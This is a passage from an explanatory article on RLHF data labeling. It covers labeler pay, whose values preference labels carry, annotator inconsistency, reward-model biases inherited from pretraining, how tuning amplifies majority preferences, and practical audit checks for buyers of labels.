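Accounts of pay per item come mostly from outside the United States. Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan who works for five labeling platforms from her home in Colombia, told the news agency AFP that she earns between 5 and 25 cents a task (*Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work*, Dawn, 2025). To make $6 an hour at 5 cents a task, she would have to finish one every 30 seconds. AFP also reported that Remotasks, a Scale AI subsidiary, pays around one cent for tasks that can take hours. Scale AI told AFP that it pays at least the minimum hourly wage in the countries where it operates.

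The two statements about Scale can't both be true of the same tasks. The company could settle the matter by publishing the pay and median completion time for each kind of task, and a buyer can require both figures in its contract.

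## Working out whose values the labels carry

Even a well-paid labeler with plenty of time needs some standard for choosing between two answers. Critics of RLHF often argue that a tuned model ends up with its labelers' values, but whether that is true of OpenAI's early models depends partly on what "values" means.

### What counts as a value

In 2019, labelers decided which continuation was happier or more descriptive, and which summary was better. In 2020, they compared summaries again. People can disagree about these standards of quality, for instance over how much detail a summary needs, but the choices reveal very little about anyone's morals or politics.

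InstructGPT's labelers judged answers to prompts from OpenAI's customers, which occasionally involved controversial subjects. Most of the prompts were ordinary. Labelers classed 45.6% as requests to generate text, 12.4% as open questions and 11.2% as brainstorming. They also marked whether an output expressed an opinion or a moral judgment, but Ouyang and colleagues found too few such outputs to show statistically significant differences between models.

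Even an ordinary request can involve values. One of the paper's sample prompts asks for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career. One answer might suggest asking for a promotion and learning a new skill, while another might suggest mentoring a colleague and spending more time with family. Nobody would mark either answer as sensitive, and the instructions don't settle which is better. A labeler who thinks work is mainly about achievement may choose differently from one who thinks it's mainly about other people. Thousands of small choices like this could affect the model more than the few that concern politics.

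### Three groups behind InstructGPT's data

Ouyang and colleagues name three groups whose preferences shaped their training data. The labelers wrote sample answers and ranked outputs. The researchers wrote the labelers' instructions and answered their questions about unclear cases. OpenAI's customers wrote all of the roughly 31,000 prompts used for reinforcement learning. These customers were a narrow group, because OpenAI admitted them from a waitlist that began with its own employees.

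Customers influenced the labels by supplying the questions, and labelers did so by choosing the better answers. Labelers didn't know how customers would use those answers. A customer might want a model that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible, which isn't necessarily what those people want. OpenAI took at most 200 prompts from any one user, which kept a few heavy users from dominating the data but didn't bring in anyone from outside these groups.

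Ouyang and colleagues didn't measure how much each group contributed. They say the model follows the stated preferences of a specific set of people, mostly the labelers and researchers. They don't claim that any of the three groups was the right one to ask.

### From labelers to labels

The argument that a model holds its labelers' values has four premises: the labelers' values differ from the public's, their choices reflect the difference, the reward model learns it from those choices, and the tuned policy keeps it. If any of these is false, the model may still have unusual values, but they must have come from somewhere else.

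InstructGPT's labelers were younger and better educated than most populations and came from an unusual mix of countries, so their values probably differed too. But OpenAI's published surveys covered the labelers' backgrounds and satisfaction with the work, not their moral or political opinions. The comparison also depends on which public they are compared with, since Americans, OpenAI's customers and the world's population differ from one another.

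For newer models, outsiders often can't check even the labelers' backgrounds. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) used ten questions to review the public documents for six model families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. He found that developers usually explain what kind of judgment they collect but give few details about how they select and train labelers, or how labelers' backgrounds might influence the data.

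The main objection is that OpenAI worked hard to keep labelers' own views out of their choices. It hired people who agreed with its researchers and gave them detailed instructions. A labeler who dislikes swearing may still rank a crude joke first if the instructions put the user's request above everything else. The label then reflects the researchers' priorities, so the labelers' backgrounds matter less, but the data is no closer to the public's views.

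Instructions cover only some cases, however. Labelers had to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which leaves open whose idea of harm they should use, as Coyne (2026) points out in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. One labeler might guess at OpenAI's policy, another might follow their own conscience, and a third might think about what most people would say. The dataset would then mix answers to three different questions.

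Some choices may reflect a labeler's state rather than their values. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, a 2026 audit framework, considers whether changes in that state while labeling could distort the labels and, through them, the reward model. If so, two people with the same values could give different answers because one was tired.

Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with chatbots and their scores for the replies, for scores that didn't reflect a stable preference. They found 44 cases in which the same person had scored identical replies to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers attributed 25 cases to people having no real preference and 14 to preferences formed on the spot. They sorted the cases partly by whether the content gave people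 anything to have a preference about, so the split between the two causes depends largely on how they defined them.

The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains 100 people's ratings of how harmful prompts are. It includes three pairs of prompts that mean the same thing in different words. In 16.7% of cases, a person's two scores for a pair were more than 30 points apart. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version.

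Inconsistent annotators also tended to rate prompts as less harmful, which helps explain why removing the most inconsistent ones changed the majority verdict on nearly a fifth of prompts. Part of this pattern may come from the scale. Someone who rates almost every prompt 95 has little room to vary, so severe raters will look more consistent than moderate ones. The annotators also rated single prompts, and people may be more consistent when they compare two answers. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model.

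### From labels to the reward model

In InstructGPT's test with five groups of labelers, the reward models predicted a held-out group's choices almost as well as the choices of the groups they were trained on. But all five groups came from one team, which OpenAI had hired through Upwork and Scale AI and screened in the same way. The test therefore can't show whether the team's values differ from other people's.

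A developer could repeat the test with people recruited elsewhere, but overall accuracy would barely reflect a disagreement confined to a few items. Suppose the choice on 1% of the items depends on a value that divides the labelers 80 to 20 and the public 20 to 80. A reward model that has learned the labelers' majority view will predict 80% of the labelers' choices on those items and 20% of the public's. That difference lowers accuracy across the whole test by only 0.6 percentage points, less than the 0.9-point margin of error in OpenAI's test. To detect it, the developer has to score the contested items separately.

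Another objection to the argument is that a reward model usually starts as a language model, which has already learned associations between words in pretraining, before it is trained on any labels. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested how long these associations last. They gave ten leading reward models prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer.

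Reward models built on Google's Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love". Those built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and independence, such as "freedom", but they also scored some relationship words highly. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens for the Llama-based models included 3.67 about relationships and 2.33 about achievement, compared with 5 and none for the Gemma-based models.

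These models could have differed because their developers used different labels, so the researchers trained their own reward models from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, using the same preference data and training settings for both. The gap between the two narrowed early in training and then stayed the same. In runs with different amounts of data, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to bring the two close together. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both after 100,000 comparisons.

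Christian and colleagues also found the same difference between Llama and Gemma in the probabilities that the original language models gave these words before preference training. This is strong evidence that the difference comes from pretraining, at least for one-word answers. Longer answers give labelers more to react to, and the controlled experiments used models of only 2 and 3 billion parameters.

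It is unclear how far this applies to InstructGPT. Its 33,000 rankings contain at least 198,000 pairs, which is above the 100,000 mark, but pairs from the same ranking overlap, and few of them concern love or freedom. On subjects that the labels rarely cover, the reward model's scores depend mostly on pretraining, so they could reflect values that OpenAI's labelers never had reason to express.

### From the reward model to the policy

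Even if the reward model captures the labelers' views exactly, tuning can change how often the model expresses them. The policy that earns the highest reward after the KL penalty is:

$$\pi(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\rho(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here ρ is the original model, *r* is the reward model's score, β is the weight of the KL penalty, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose there are only two possible answers, A and B, and a share *p* of labelers prefer A. In the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between their scores is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), so the odds of the tuned model giving A are:

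$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\rho(A)}{\rho(B)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If labelers split 60 to 40 between two answers, the score gap is log 1.5, or 0.41. With a KL weight of 0.1, tuning multiplies the odds of the majority's answer by 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. If the original model was equally likely to give either answer, the tuned model gives the majority's answer about 98% of the time.

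| Labelers who prefer A | Score gap | How often the tuned model gives A (β = 0.1) | How often the tuned model gives A (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 60% | 51% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 88% | 55% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 98% | 60% |
| 70% | 0.85 | 99.98% | 70% |

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) derives this result and shows that it also holds for direct preference optimization, which has no separate reward model. With a KL weight of 1 and even starting odds, the model would match the labelers' split. But developers often use much smaller weights, because a large weight also keeps the model from improving in other ways.

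The calculation describes the best possible policy, and real training usually stops before reaching it. Developers may also rescale the reward model's scores, which changes the gap. The 98% therefore illustrates the direction and possible size of the effect, but nobody measured it in InstructGPT.

The tuned model's answers also depend on the original model. If the original model gave answer A only 1% of the time, the tuned model in the 60–40 example would give A about 37% of the time, even though most labelers preferred it. If the original model never gave an answer, the tuned model won't either, whatever the answer's score. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme case, in which a minority opinion disappears completely, "preference collapse" and reports it in experiments with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B.

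So a developer can hire a perfectly representative group of labelers and still get a model that almost never expresses what 40% of them think. This is a problem for an argument in González Barman, Lohse and de Regt's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a philosophical case for more diverse labelers, that individual labelers don't need to be balanced because balanced outputs can emerge from people with distinct and even one-sided views. That can work when the labelers' different views help them catch different errors. But when labelers want opposite answers to the same question, a model trained in the ordinary way gives the larger group's answer nearly every time.

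Labelers may also influence the policy more through the answers they write than through the ones they choose. *Value Drifts* (2025) found that fine-tuning on example answers generally set the values of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, and that later preference training rarely changed them. InstructGPT's labelers wrote many of its example answers. If the same pattern holds for GPT-3, those answers are a better place to start looking for the labelers' values than the rankings.

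The argument is weakest in its middle steps. OpenAI's labelers were an unusual group, and tuning can strengthen whatever the reward model has learned. But nobody has shown that the choices InstructGPT's labelers made reflected different values from the public's, and nobody has separated the labelers' influence from that of the researchers and of pretraining.

### Measuring the opinions of finished models

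Researchers have also tried to infer whose values the labels carry by comparing models' opinions with those of different groups of people. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar et al., 2023) compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with people who had answered US opinion surveys. Some of the models had learned only from internet text, while others had also been tuned on human feedback. The models are now obsolete, and the comparison couldn't isolate the labelers' influence because tuned and untuned models also differ in their instructions, prompts and training method.

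In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) applied a similar test directly to seven open reward models. For each survey question, she had each model score every answer and converted the scores into percentages. She then measured how closely these matched the percentages of people who chose each answer, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

How closely a reward model matched a group of people depended more on the model than on the group. For all PRISM respondents together, the match ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 across the seven models. But the order of the groups was fairly similar from model to model, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 on the US survey questions. The closest matches were with people from the American South who had less formal education.

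That doesn't look much like the degree-holding freelancers of the InstructGPT surveys, although none of the seven models came from OpenAI. Five separate teams built them, so the similar order may come from something the models share, such as pretraining on similar text. The method may also contribute, because a reward model that gives every answer a similar score will produce almost even percentages, which match a group with mixed opinions better than one with strong opinions. Elle did find poor matches with people at the political extremes. Surveying the labelers with the same questions would show much better whether their opinions carried over.

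Other audits examine the preference data itself. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) used an independent reward model to check whether the chosen answer in each pair of several public datasets scored higher than the rejected one. The model often scored the rejected answer higher in UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 had supplied the ratings, and in HelpSteer, where the pairs came from averaged scores. Such pairs are worth reading, but the scores don't show whether the model or the original label is right, since the model has biases from its own labels and pretraining.

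A popular theory holds that ChatGPT uses "delve" so often because labelers in Africa, where the word is supposedly more common in formal English, rewarded it. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) treats human feedback as one of several possible causes, including the choice of algorithm and an association between such words and scientific writing. It concludes that working out how much each contributed isn't straightforward.

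A high count of "delve" is not enough to establish the theory about African labelers. Its supporters would also have to show that African labelers made a large share of the comparisons, that they favored answers with the word over otherwise identical ones, and that the model used it more after learning from their choices. The well-known reports about Kenyan workers don't show any of this, because those workers labeled toxic text for a filter.

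### Three roles for a labeler

The developer's reason for hiring labelers determines whether it is a problem that they differ from the public. Coyne, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, distinguishes three roles. In the extension role, labelers apply the developer's judgment to cases it has no time to decide. In the evidence role, they tell the developer something it doesn't know, either a fact or a community's views. In the authority role, they have a right to decide because they represent the people the system will affect.

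| Role | Whom to hire | A suitable question | How to check the work | What to do with disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the developer would | Which answer best fits the policy? | Compare with the developer's own labels | Treat it as error and use the majority's answer |
| Evidence about facts | Experts | Given what you know, is this true? | Measure agreement between labelers | Usually use the majority's answer |
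| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Don't require agreement with the developer or one another | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to write this? | Don't require agreement with the developer or one another | Use a procedure that people would accept as fair |

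Coyne classifies OpenAI's 2019, 2020 and 2022 projects as extension, in which the developer wants labelers to copy its researchers' choices. He argues that complaints about unrepresentative labelers therefore miss the point, and that the labels should be judged by how often they matched the researchers' choices. The 2019 summary labels did badly on that test because they rarely matched.

His example of evidence is a 2022 Anthropic project that mostly let its workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant and didn't remove people for disagreeing. For authority, he cites "jury learning", which models each annotator separately and requires the developer to state which groups should decide a case, and in what proportion.

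A developer runs into trouble when it mixes the roles. If it wants to learn what a community finds offensive but fires everyone who disagrees with its staff, it will mostly hear its own opinion. Coyne sees a small inconsistency like this in InstructGPT's screening, which tested whether candidates agreed with the researchers but also asked which groups' sensitive speech they could recognize. This criticism seems too strict, because the researchers may have wanted their model to respect what other groups find offensive, and hiring people who know those groups would help do that. Coyne himself allows for cases where the developer's preference is to follow someone else's standard.

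He is more persuasive about developers who claim that the public or independent experts set a model's values but keep control of the instructions and the final say themselves. The labelers then appear responsible for harm, although the developer still makes the important decisions.

Coyne recommends choosing a role for each kind of question instead of one for the whole project. A developer can decide its model's tone itself, but it should ask experts about medication doses, ask a community what offends its members, and leave politically divisive questions to a representative group. Separate processes cost more, and someone still has to decide how much weight to give each one when they conflict.

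Authority is the hardest role to carry out. The developer has to accept decisions it dislikes, and for a product sold worldwide it isn't clear whom a representative sample should represent. Majority rule is also easier to accept when people who lose on one question can win on another. If the same 40% lose every time, and the tuned model almost never expresses their views as a result, they have little reason to think the process is fair.

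### Checks a buyer can run

Before ordering labels, a buyer should write down the labelers' role for each type of item and word the question to match. Chalkidis also asks who chose the model's objectives and which one comes first when they conflict, two decisions that developers often leave vague.

The buyer also needs to know how many items involve contested values. Two people can read a random sample of a few hundred prompts and mark those where a reasonable person could prefer either answer on moral, political or cultural grounds. If they find almost none, the labelers' opinions matter much less than their care and skill. If they find many, *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) suggests treating the labeling like a survey, by choosing labelers who reflect the target population and keeping a record of their disagreements.

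To find out whether labelers differ from that population, the buyer can give them a short, anonymous questionnaire taken from a public opinion survey and compare their answers with the survey's results. A second group, recruited through a different channel, can label a sample of the contested items. With about 400 independent answers from each group, the buyer has roughly an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference in how often the groups choose, say, the more cautious answer. If each person labels many items, the buyer needs more answers, because one person's choices tend to be similar.

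Repeating and rewording a few items will show whether these preferences are stable. Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend randomizing the order of the answers and recording which annotator gave each response. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency in the study's data, so buyers can't avoid inconsistent annotators by screening for those traits.

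Once the labels arrive, the buyer can look for values that nobody intended to include. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a method in which an AI model turns a set of preferences into short written principles, and AI annotators then test how well the principles explain the choices. If the method produced a principle such as "prefer the answer that avoids taking a position", the buyer would know where to look. The buyer would still need to check the principle against the original labels, because the AI model may suggest one that sounds right but that the labelers didn't follow.

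Training two reward models on the same labels, but starting from different language models, helps separate the labelers' influence from that of pretraining. If the two models rank contested items in opposite orders, the labels weren't enough to determine the ranking, and the buyer needs more labels on that subject or has to decide the question openly.

As a last check, the buyer can take 50 contested prompts, sample 100 answers to each from the model before and after tuning, and compare the proportions with the labelers' split. If labelers divided 60 to 40 and the tuned model gives one side's answer 98 times out of 100, recruiting more labelers won't help. The buyer can instead strengthen the KL penalty, train the model to present both views, or let users choose between them.
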